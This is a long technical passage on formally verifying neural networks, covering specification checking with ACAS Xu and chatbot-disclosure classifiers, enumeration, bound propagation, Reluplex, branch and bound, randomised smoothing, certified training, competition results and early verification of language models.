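A collision is easy to define by distance, but honesty, harmlessness and the absence of manipulation are much harder to express in terms of a language model's inputs and outputs. To prove a chatbot harmless in the form "f(x) is in Y", someone would have to define the set Y of harmless replies. But the same reply about a lethal dose may help a nurse and endanger someone in crisis. Honesty depends on how a reply relates to what the system treats as true, which nobody can yet read reliably from its weights. Manipulation depends on how a message changes the reader's mind, which is not part of the output.

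Researchers therefore prove something related that they can define. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general method for doing this with text, and some of the same researchers built a competition benchmark from it. Half of the benchmark concerns recognising when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. This is a small part of honesty, and it is included because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. The other half concerns medical questions, where bad advice could cause harm.

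The method starts with a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and generates variants with the same meaning, from misspellings to complete paraphrases. A language model converts each variant into an embedding, a list of numbers (30 in the benchmark) chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The smallest box B that contains all these lists becomes the input range, and the property is

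for all v in B, c(v) = "asks whether this is a machine",

where c is a small classifier with 128 hidden nodes. Verifiers can handle this easily, and Ladner and colleagues describe 1,080 such properties with a limit of 20 seconds each.

The proof covers every point in the box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning may fall inside it. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap, and they propose measuring it by generating new variants and checking how well the verified regions cover them. ACAS Xu also converts the world into numbers, but with a few lines of geometry that an engineer can check. Here the conversion depends on a language model much larger than the classifier, and the proof does not cover that model.

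Even a perfect classifier would only recognise the question, so proving it correct would not show that the chatbot answers honestly. The substitute becomes more useful if ordinary software acts on the classifier's result, for example by bypassing the chatbot and displaying a fixed statement that the user is talking to a machine. The proof then supports a real but very narrow guarantee of honesty. Another possible substitute is the property that the chatbot's replies always score below some limit when a second model rates them for harm. A proof of this would cover only the scores, so any mistake the second model makes in judging harm would weaken the guarantee.

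### Checking a specification

Nobody can prove that a formula captures a wish, but several cheap checks can show that it does not.

The first is to try to satisfy the specification with a useless system. For example, every ACAS Xu network could be replaced with one that always gives "strong left" a score of 0, "clear of conflict" a score of 1 and everything else a score of 2. The drone would fly in circles, but the replacement would satisfy the first four and the ninth of the ten properties. The competition checks the first four on all 45 networks and the others on one network each, so the replacement would pass 181 of the 186 tests. It would fail the sixth and tenth properties, which require "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away. Each property that forbids a harm should therefore be paired with one that requires the system to do its job.

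A specification can also be trivial because no input satisfies its precondition. If a typing error puts a lower limit above the upper one, a verifier will correctly report that the property holds for every input in the range, since there are none. Asking the verifier to find any input in the range catches this. Errors are easy to make in the competition's original format, which requires the author to describe a counterexample instead of the property itself. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a robustness property can take one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in this format. They describe two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, that let engineers write properties in a form closer to the mathematics.

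The engineer can also check a property against known accidents, asking whether each situation lies within X and whether the formula forbids what the system did. The collision that Bak and Tran report, at 964.1 feet per second, lies outside X for the first four ACAS Xu properties, which all require the drone to be flying at 980 feet per second or more. Checking that the formula allows known good behaviour is just as useful. Trying the second property on cases where repeating an earlier turn was acceptable would have shown that it was too strict before anyone used computing time on it.

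Finally, someone who has not seen the original request should translate the formula back into plain language. A careful reader who had only the numbers in the third ACAS Xu property might write, "When two very fast aircraft are less than a second from meeting nearly head-on, and the intruder's heading is slightly to one particular side, the network recommends a turn in either direction." The engineer who asked for a system that avoids collisions can then say whether that is what they meant.

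## Checking a neural network against a property

Once a formula matches what the engineer meant, a verifier has to check whether the network satisfies it. The methods range from running the network on every input to sampling it with random noise. They differ in how much computation they need and in what their results mean, so anyone who receives a "holds" or an "unknown" needs to know which method produced it.

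### Running every input

Exhaustive enumeration requires no theory of neural networks, and the computation it needs depends mainly on the number of input combinations in the range. A network with five 8-bit inputs has 256⁵ = 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 1.1 trillion.

Whether 2⁴⁰ inputs are too many to check depends on how fast the network runs. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, timed two networks that imitate ACAS Xu. One processor core ran 860,672 inputs through a network with five layers of 50 nodes in 0.384 seconds, and through one with seven layers of 100 nodes in 0.866 seconds. At these speeds, one core would take about 6 to 13 days to run 2⁴⁰ inputs. The runs are independent, so 100 cores would finish in about one to three hours.

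Testing every possible input is infeasible for images. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of a standard handwritten digit, has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each. That gives 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible pictures, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even if we test only small changes to one picture, letting each pixel shift by up to 2 steps, each pixel can take five values, which leaves 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, pictures.

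ACAS Xu has few inputs, but they are continuous measurements, so Jia and Rinard had to reduce them to a finite set of values. They added a layer in front of the network that rounds each measurement to the nearest value in the lookup table used for training. The table has 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which gives 860,672 combinations. The extra layer adds about 2% to the running time. Bak and Tran later applied the same idea to the closed loop.

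One pass over the grid can settle any number of properties, because only the check on the outputs changes. The network's complexity also barely affects enumeration. ReluVal is a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations. On the ninth ACAS Xu property, which concerns a nearby intruder, it took 0.6 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger one, while enumerating the whole grid took less than a second for both. Enumeration can also run on the same software and hardware as the finished product, so the proof covers the arithmetic that the aircraft will use.

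The result is exact, but like Bak and Tran's proof it applies only when the network's inputs are rounded. The rounding is coarse, with neighbouring angles 9 degrees apart and neighbouring speeds 50 feet per second apart. Jia and Rinard justify it by citing earlier simulations in which looking up the nearest table entry gave effective advice. A complete check also has to include grid points outside a property's range if inputs inside the range round to them. For example, the ninth property covers angles down to −0.4 radians, but −0.4 rounds to −0.47. Jia and Rinard's definition includes such points, although the 60 grid points they count for this property appear to leave them out.

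### Bounding the output

When a range contains too many inputs to run, the verifier has to handle them together. Bound propagation does this by calculating limits on each node from the limits on the nodes before it. A small network shows how it works. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂.

The output y is the distance between the two inputs, so it never exceeds 1. Suppose the verifier has to prove that y ≤ 1.5.

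Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, stores only a lowest and a highest value for each node. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1. Adding their upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove the property, as in the earlier example with one input. The bound is loose because the intervals don't record that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs.

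Linear bounds keep that record. Suppose a ReLU receives a value z that lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, meaning that the verifier does not know which side of the bend z falls on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe how a verifier can then trap the ReLU between two straight lines:

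αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1 and u = 1 it becomes (z + 1)/2, so

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2.

When the verifier adds these, the inputs cancel and leave y ≤ 1. This proves the property and happens to be the exact maximum.

The lower line leaves the verifier a choice. Using α₁ for the first node and α₂ for the second gives

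y ≥ α₁(x₁ − x₂) + α₂(x₂ − x₁) = (α₁ − α₂)(x₁ − x₂).

With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the right side can fall to −1. With α₁ = α₂, it is always 0, which is the true minimum. Verifiers look for good values of α by gradient ascent, making small, repeated adjustments much like those used to train a network. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, so stopping the search early can weaken the bound but not make it false. CROWN carries linear bounds backwards from the output to the inputs, and α-CROWN adds the search for α.

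Bounds of this kind are quick to compute. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, CROWN took a second or less per image on most of the small image classifiers tested. But its failure to prove a property is only weak evidence that the property is false. On one digit classifier, CROWN proved robustness for only 1% of the test images, while a slower method proved it for 70.5% of the same images.

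An engineer with a new property to check can start with a simple tool. SuperSimple, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is deliberately basic and meant as a baseline. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if none of these succeeds.

Linear bounds cannot prove some true properties, however well the verifier chooses its lines. In the small network, h₁ and h₂ can never both exceed 0.4, because one of them is always 0. But when x₁ = x₂, both upper lines equal 0.5, so the bounds allow h₁ = h₂ = 0.45, and proving the property requires considering cases separately.

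### Splitting on the ReLUs

If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0. If it is negative, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = x₂ − x₁. One node is 0 in each case, so they never both exceed 0.4. The same split proves y ≤ 1 even with interval arithmetic, because in each case y is a single difference between two numbers from 0 to 1.

Splitting on every unstable ReLU divides the problem into cases where the network is linear, and a computer can solve each case exactly. This gives a complete verifier, but n unstable ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, that could mean about 10⁹⁰ cases. Practical methods all try to avoid checking most of them.

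Reluplex, the algorithm of Katz and colleagues, searches for a counterexample to the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each ReLU as two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It splits a ReLU into its two linear cases only as a last resort.

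Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes y = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), which matches the small network above when x₂ is fixed at 0. The task is to find an x₁ between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5.

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too small, so the solver sets y to 0.5.
2. Since y = h₁ + h₂, the solver raises h₁ to 0.5 to restore the equation.
3. The first ReLU now has an output of 0.5 and an input of 0, which is inconsistent. The solver raises its input to 0.5.
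4. That input equals x₁, so x₁ becomes 0.5. The second ReLU's input becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0.

All the equations and limits now hold, and x₁ = 0.5 is the answer. The solver found it without a single split.

Some ReLUs break again after each repair. In Katz and colleagues' implementation, the solver splits on a ReLU after five attempts to fix it. Each split narrows the possible values of other nodes, which often settles their ReLUs. Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs to settle the rest. When a branch leads to a contradiction, the solver traces the cause. If it is eight splits deep and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can abandon the sixth, seventh and eighth at once. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

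This made the ACAS Xu proofs feasible but slow. Proving the third property took 52,080 splits across 42 networks and about 11 minutes per network. The first property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Proving it took an average of 2.7 hours per network on 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

Mixed-integer programming hands the same problem to a general-purpose optimiser. For each unstable ReLU, the engineer introduces a variable d that must be either 0 or 1 and writes

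h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ud, h ≤ z − l(1 − d).

If d = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h = z. If d = 0, the first and third force h = 0. The optimiser first lets d take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but inexact. Eliminating d from the last two conditions gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the same upper line as before. The optimiser then improves on this approximation by fixing one d after another at 0 or 1. Tight values of l and u help by reducing the number of unstable ReLUs and lowering the line for those that remain.

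General-purpose optimisers do poorly when they have to split often. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries about ACAS Xu to the commercial optimiser Gurobi. It solved three within a second or so but did not solve the other five within four hours. According to its logs, only those five needed splits. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, after computing tight limits with α-CROWN.

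### Branch and bound

α,β-CROWN usually combines linear bounds with splitting, a scheme called branch and bound. The scheme is easiest to describe for a property of the form f(x) > 0. Other properties can be rewritten in this form. For example, y < 1.5 becomes 1.5 − y > 0.

1. The verifier calculates l and u for every node, then a lower bound on f over the whole range. If this bound is positive, the property holds and the work is over.
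2. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and divides the problem in two. One subproblem contains the inputs for which z ≥ 0, and the other contains those for which z < 0.
3. It calculates a new lower bound on f in each subproblem. The bounds are usually tighter because one ReLU fewer needs an approximation.
4. It discards every subproblem with a positive bound, and every one that contains no inputs at all.
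5. It splits the remaining subproblems on further ReLUs and repeats the process until none are left, a counterexample turns up, or time runs out.

The β in the verifier's name refers to a correction in the third step. In the half of the small network's range where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, the value of y is x₁ − x₂, which cannot be negative. Ordinary bound propagation uses the split to simplify the ReLUs but then drops this condition. It computes the bound only from the fact that each input lies between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound of −1.

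To restore the condition, the verifier subtracts β(x₁ − x₂) from the output, where β is any number from 0 upwards. The subtracted amount is never negative in this half, so the result is still a lower bound:

y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − β(x₁ − x₂) = (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂).

With β = 0 the bound is −1, as before, and with β = 1 it is 0, which is exact. As with α, every permitted β gives a valid bound, and the verifier improves β by gradient ascent.

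Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers used linear programming to handle such conditions. This gives good bounds but is slow, and it benefits little from the graphics processors that speed up most neural-network calculations. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per property. A verifier based on linear programming examined an average of 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds and left 36% of the properties undecided. The β method examined about 208,000 branches in 118 seconds and left 3% undecided. It processed branches roughly 4,000 times faster, though some of that speedup came from better hardware.

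The order of the splits also affects the running time. The 118-second figure comes from a version that picks a few promising ReLUs, quickly calculates the bounds each split would give, and chooses the best. A version that used only a rough estimate took 226 seconds.

Wang and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete. Once the verifier has split on every unstable ReLU, each subproblem is linear and its bound can be made exact. A complete verifier must also detect combinations of signs that no input can produce, such as x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ both being positive. Otherwise, it could be left with an empty subproblem for which it can never prove anything. The lower bound of an empty subproblem rises without limit as β is adjusted, so the verifier can identify and discard it.

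A run that ends without a verdict can still be useful. The weakest bound over all the subproblems is valid for the whole range, so a verifier that failed to prove y ≤ 1.5 may have proved y ≤ 1.6. The engineer can check whether 1.6 is safe enough, which may cost less than buying more computing time.

For networks with few inputs, splitting the input ranges often works better than splitting the ReLUs. Halving the ranges of x₁ and x₂ in the small network gives four squares, and interval arithmetic proves y ≤ 1 on each. With 784 pixels, though, halving every range would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. The verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They also describe an addition to α,β-CROWN that removes the part of a subproblem where a violation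 is already impossible, so that later bounds cover a smaller region. The developers say this can cut the running time by more than half on some stability properties of control systems.

### Certificates from random noise

Even a tool in a verification competition can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, which entered in 2026, samples the network at evenly spread points, then searches for more extreme outputs starting from the most promising points. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds, a verdict its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues note that the verifier NNV also has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

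Randomised smoothing also uses sampling, but with a theorem that specifies what the samples establish. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g around any existing classifier f, instead of analysing f itself. Given an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when random noise is added to x. The noise is Gaussian, so the change to each pixel follows a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.5 is enough to obscure much of the picture.

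Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most likely class, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The theorem states that g's answer stays the same for every change to x that is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

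Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then the radius is R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. An attacker could change one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or 100 pixels by 16 steps each, without changing g's answer. If pA were 0.6 and pB 0.4, the radius would shrink to 0.13.

The reasoning is simplest with two classes. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, so some copies may cross into the other class. Cohen and colleagues show that, among classifiers that start with 90% of the votes, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, 1.28σ from the original image. After the move, the original class keeps a share of Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The share reaches one half when d = 1.28σ, which is 0.64. Every other classifier that starts with 90% keeps at least as many votes,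 so the theorem needs no information about the inside of f, which is why smoothing works for networks far too large for the other methods.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on an estimate. The procedure first runs f on 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class. It then runs f on another 100,000 and counts how many receive that class. If 90,000 do, pA is at least 0.897 with 99.9% confidence. pB is then at most the remainder, 0.103, and the radius falls slightly to 0.63. If the lower limit on pA is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

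The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the formula for failure-free testing applies, with 0.001 in place of 0.05. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.001 gives a p of about 6.9/n, so pA is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9, even if f assigns every image the same class.

The certificate comes from random trials, but it gives more assurance than the same number of ordinary tests. A tester usually has to assume that the trials resemble real use. Here the certifier generates the noise, so the trials have exactly the distribution that the theorem requires. The only uncertainty comes from that noise, and the guarantee covers even the worst change an attacker could make within the radius. Each certificate still has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

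The guarantee applies to g, not f, so a manufacturer who certifies the smoothed classifier and then installs the original network has no proof about the product. If the manufacturer installs g, the product must also estimate the most likely class from samples. Cohen and colleagues report that certifying one large photograph took 110 seconds, while classifying it with 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies, g abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000. An attacker can also make abstentions much more common by bringing the vote close to even while staying within the radius. Abstaining may be acceptable in a photo-tagging service, but a car that must recognize stop signs needs a safe way to proceed without an answer.

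The certified region may also have the wrong shape for the property. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Changing every one of them by a single brightness step produces a change of length 1.5, more than twice the example's radius of R = 0.64. The certificate therefore does not cover this change, although nobody would notice it. Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger region can be certified if pA and pB are all that is known about f. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), a survey, describes later work that uses other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

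### Training networks to be easy to verify

The difficulty of a proof depends on the network as well as the verifier, so developers can make verification easier by changing how they train the network. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each example. Certified training instead reduces the worst error that the bounds allow anywhere in a small box around each example. This favours networks with tight bounds, which tend to have smaller weights and fewer unstable ReLUs, so the verifier needs few splits or none.

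Training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate, as the small network shows. Interval arithmetic gave y ≤ 2, so it could not prove y ≤ 1.5. If training reduces the weights on h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 0.75, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1.5, which proves the property. But the network now outputs only three quarters of the distance between x₁ and x₂, and its error can reach 0.25. The original network already satisfied the property, so training made it less accurate only because interval arithmetic was too imprecise to prove this.

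Something similar happens in real networks. Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with an established form of certified training, whose developers had reported that it often drove many weights to exactly zero. With the same small architecture, smoothing did better at all but the smallest radii, and they attribute this to the other method's zeroed weights. They also noted in 2019 that exact verifiers could handle networks with about 100,000 activations only if training had limited what the networks could express.

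A developer can reduce the trade-off by combining the two kinds of error. One image classifier in the 2026 competition was trained mainly by adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the network and trains it on the inputs that fool it. Its training objective also includes an error based on interval arithmetic, with a weight of only 0.01. Adversarial training can improve a network's actual robustness, but it does not aim for tight bounds, and Wang and colleagues found networks trained this way challenging to verify.

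Smoothing also requires developers to train f on noisy images, because ordinary training doesn't include images with so much noise. Accuracy falls as the noise increases. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, g classified 67% of unaltered photographs correctly with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. More noise permits larger certified radii, so a developer who wants protection against larger changes has to accept more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

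Lost accuracy should be part of the safety assessment, because a less accurate network can have more images for which a robustness proof shows only that a wrong answer is stable. Rounding the inputs avoids most of this loss when a network has few inputs. Jia and Rinard's rounding layer leaves the network's answers at the table's grid points unchanged, and their larger network chose the same action as the table at 98.5% of those points. Any loss from rounding occurs between the grid points, where simulation can measure it.

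| Method | What "holds" guarantees | Main cost | What "unknown" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enumeration | The property holds for every input in a finite range. If the inputs are rounded, this applies only to the network with rounding. | One run of the network per input | The program has not finished, and any remaining input could violate the property. |
| Interval or linear bounds | The property holds for every input in the range. | Often a second or less for a small image classifier | The bounds were too loose. The property may well hold. |
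| Complete search (Reluplex, mixed-integer programming, branch and bound) | The property holds for every input in the range. | Seconds to hours, and in the worst case twice as much for each additional unstable ReLU | Time ran out. More time would eventually give a verdict, and a weaker bound may already be available. |
| Randomised smoothing | The smoothed classifier's answer is constant within the radius R, with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. | About 100,000 runs of the network per certificate, and some accuracy | No class was clearly above half of the votes. More samples may help if the vote was close. |
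| Certified training, then a verifier | The same as for the verifier used, but only for the specially trained network. | Slower training and lower accuracy | The same as for the verifier used. |

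## Finding out what is too large or too hard to verify

An engineer whose verifier returns "unknown" can give it more time, try another tool or change the system. The right choice depends on what the best current verifiers can handle and on the limits that will apply to any future verifier.

### What the best verifiers can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a problem into cases, settled 46%. It found almost as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 544 proofs, so most of the proofs needed more than quick bounds.

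An engineer with a new network should not expect a 94% chance of success, because the entrants voted on which benchmarks to include and most benchmarks had to fit into about six hours of computing. Some proposers also made their benchmarks harder by removing the instances that a simple method could prove. The table shows the range of networks, including two small vision transformers, which apply the design behind today's language models to images.

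| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Logic puzzles written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 seconds |
| Generator of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes |
| VGGNet16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes |

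Accuracy limits verification as much as size does. One benchmark uses six image classifiers whose developer trained them to be easy to verify. For each network, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image to prove local robustness on 10,000 test images. The table gives the results for the four networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
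|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, taking about 35 days of computing without producing a result. The timeouts make it impossible to say which of the two networks at 2/255 is more robust, though a faster verifier would settle the question. The standard network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, and the wide one on between 60.28% and 74.61%, depending on how the unfinished checks would have ended.

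At 8/255, the developer would need a better network, because a faster verifier would hardly help. Even if every unfinished check ended in a proof, the standard network would be robust on only 36.83% of the images. For at least another 20%, the network classifies the original correctly, but the verifier has found a change that makes the network misclassify the image.

### Why parameter count misleads

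The vision transformers have about 1/1,800 as many parameters as VGGNet16, yet their designers had to simplify them to make verification feasible. They cut the networks to two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced one standard component. The networks classify only about 60% of images correctly, and the benchmark allows each pixel to change by just 1/255.

Transformers are hard to verify because of self-attention, which computes how much each part of the input should influence the others. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by constants, but self-attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) identifies these products as a main source of difficulty. If both numbers equal x, which lies between −1 and 1, their product is x² and can't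 be negative. Interval arithmetic treats the two numbers as independent, so it allows a product of −1. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

The number of inputs also affects how hard a network is to verify. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Between the lines, the network is linear. Since n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, 300 ReLUs produce at most 45,151 pieces, and a computer can check every one. With 100 inputs, the same number of ReLUs can produce more than 10⁶⁰ pieces. This helps explain how a lattice network with 67 million parameters, many of them zero, can be a reasonable target for verification when it has only two inputs.

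A narrower input range also makes verification easier, because fewer ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within it. The VGGNet16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole photograph, so you can't judge how much a proof covers from the network's 138 million parameters.

Two networks can even compute the same function and differ in difficulty. Suppose a node's ReLU is stable because its value z always lies between 1 and 3. A developer could replace z with

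2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z),

which always equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs. A benchmark called Relusplitter uses changes of this general kind to turn easy instances into hard ones. An engineer whose verifier has run out of time can therefore look for an equivalent network with fewer unstable ReLUs before buying more computing power.

### What researchers have proved about language models

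A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. It writes a reply by choosing one token, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. GPT-2, a 2019 model that researchers often use because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. There are therefore about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to run.

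*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies bound propagation to the internal numbers of the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to test whether the most likely next token stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt change slightly. With changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. Its bounds include a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54%, but some of the certificates in the experiments were wrong. Raising the multiplier to 2 removed all the observed errors. This is good experimental evidence, but it doesn't prove that no errors exist, because the multiplier was chosen based on the errors seen in the experiments.

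The embedding gap is a problem here too, since such a small range may contain no other prompt that a user could type. Robustness also fails for many rewordings. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) replaced a single word with a synonym, and GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases.

Researchers often explain a model by training a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, then interpreting the simpler network. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound how far such an imitation could differ from the real GPT-2 layer when words are replaced with synonyms, which is a narrower problem than verifying GPT-2's output. The bounds were loosest in the later layers, but attacks also found larger differences there, so the verifier was not the only cause. Training the imitation with verification in mind cut the bound for one layer by about 90%.

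Even this analysis takes each layer separately. Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they built each layer's input range from sampled rewordings instead of carrying one range through all the earlier layers. The resulting ranges may not cover other rewordings. The team behind NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the competition, is working on the scaling problem and has proposed ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets of values intended for large GPT models.

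Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) verified much larger models in *BEAVER* by fixing the prompt and analysing the replies. Their verifier runs the model normally and explores its possible replies as a tree, always extending the most probable unfinished reply. A separate program, the oracle, judges each finished reply. Suppose the replies judged acceptable so far have a total probability of 0.7, the unacceptable ones 0.2 and the unfinished ones 0.1. The probability of an acceptable reply must then lie between 0.7 and 0.8. Exploring further narrows this range, and the bounds are valid whenever the program stops.

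Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, taking about two minutes per prompt. They classed a prompt as safe if the probability of an acceptable reply was at least 90%, and as risky otherwise. A test of insecure code used 300 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was provably risky on 155 of them and provably safe on 25. The bounds were too wide to classify the other 120.

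A "safe" verdict is weak here because it allows insecure code in up to one reply in ten. To prove a rate below one in a million, the verifier would have to explore replies until less than a millionth of the total probability remained unexplored, which becomes much harder as replies get longer. Wadhwa and colleagues limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens, about a sentence or two. Their bounds apply only when the model samples replies from its unmodified probabilities, and many products adjust these. The oracle for insecure code checks for known patterns, so it can accept insecure code that matches none of them.

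The method can still reveal problems that reading a model's output would miss. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the oracle, the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of failing in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another.

A proof for one prompt does not cover others, but sampling can extend the result to a population of prompts. In a privacy test, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random from a large set and computed bounds for each. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the set were risky for every model, meaning the model had more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked collection. They also cite statistical certificates for bias, multi-turn conversations and how AI agents choose tools. Like ordinary tests, all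 such certificates depend on sampling from the right population.

Researchers have bounded the behaviour of GPT-2 over very small ranges, and of a 70-billion-parameter model on single prompts with short replies. Neither result comes close to proving that a large model never helps a user do harm.

### What the impossibility theorems forbid

Three well-known results could suggest that this gap will never close. Each forbids something specific.

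Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, which here is a counterexample. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, though nobody has proved it.

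We can see why verification is this hard by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has variables that are each true (1) or false (0), and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The task is to choose values that make every clause true, which is an NP-complete problem.

1. The example clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. For values of 0 and 1, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) equals 1 in that case and 0 in every other. The network has one such node for each clause.
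2. The network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, so it needs a penalty for the values in between. For each variable, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise.
3. The output y is the sum of all these terms. It is never negative, and it equals 0 only when every variable is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

The property "y > 0 for every input" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was always fast, sound and complete would solve every such puzzle quickly. The competition's logic benchmark uses similar networks, with answers known in advance. These networks need only one hidden layer, and *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that verification is already hard at that depth.

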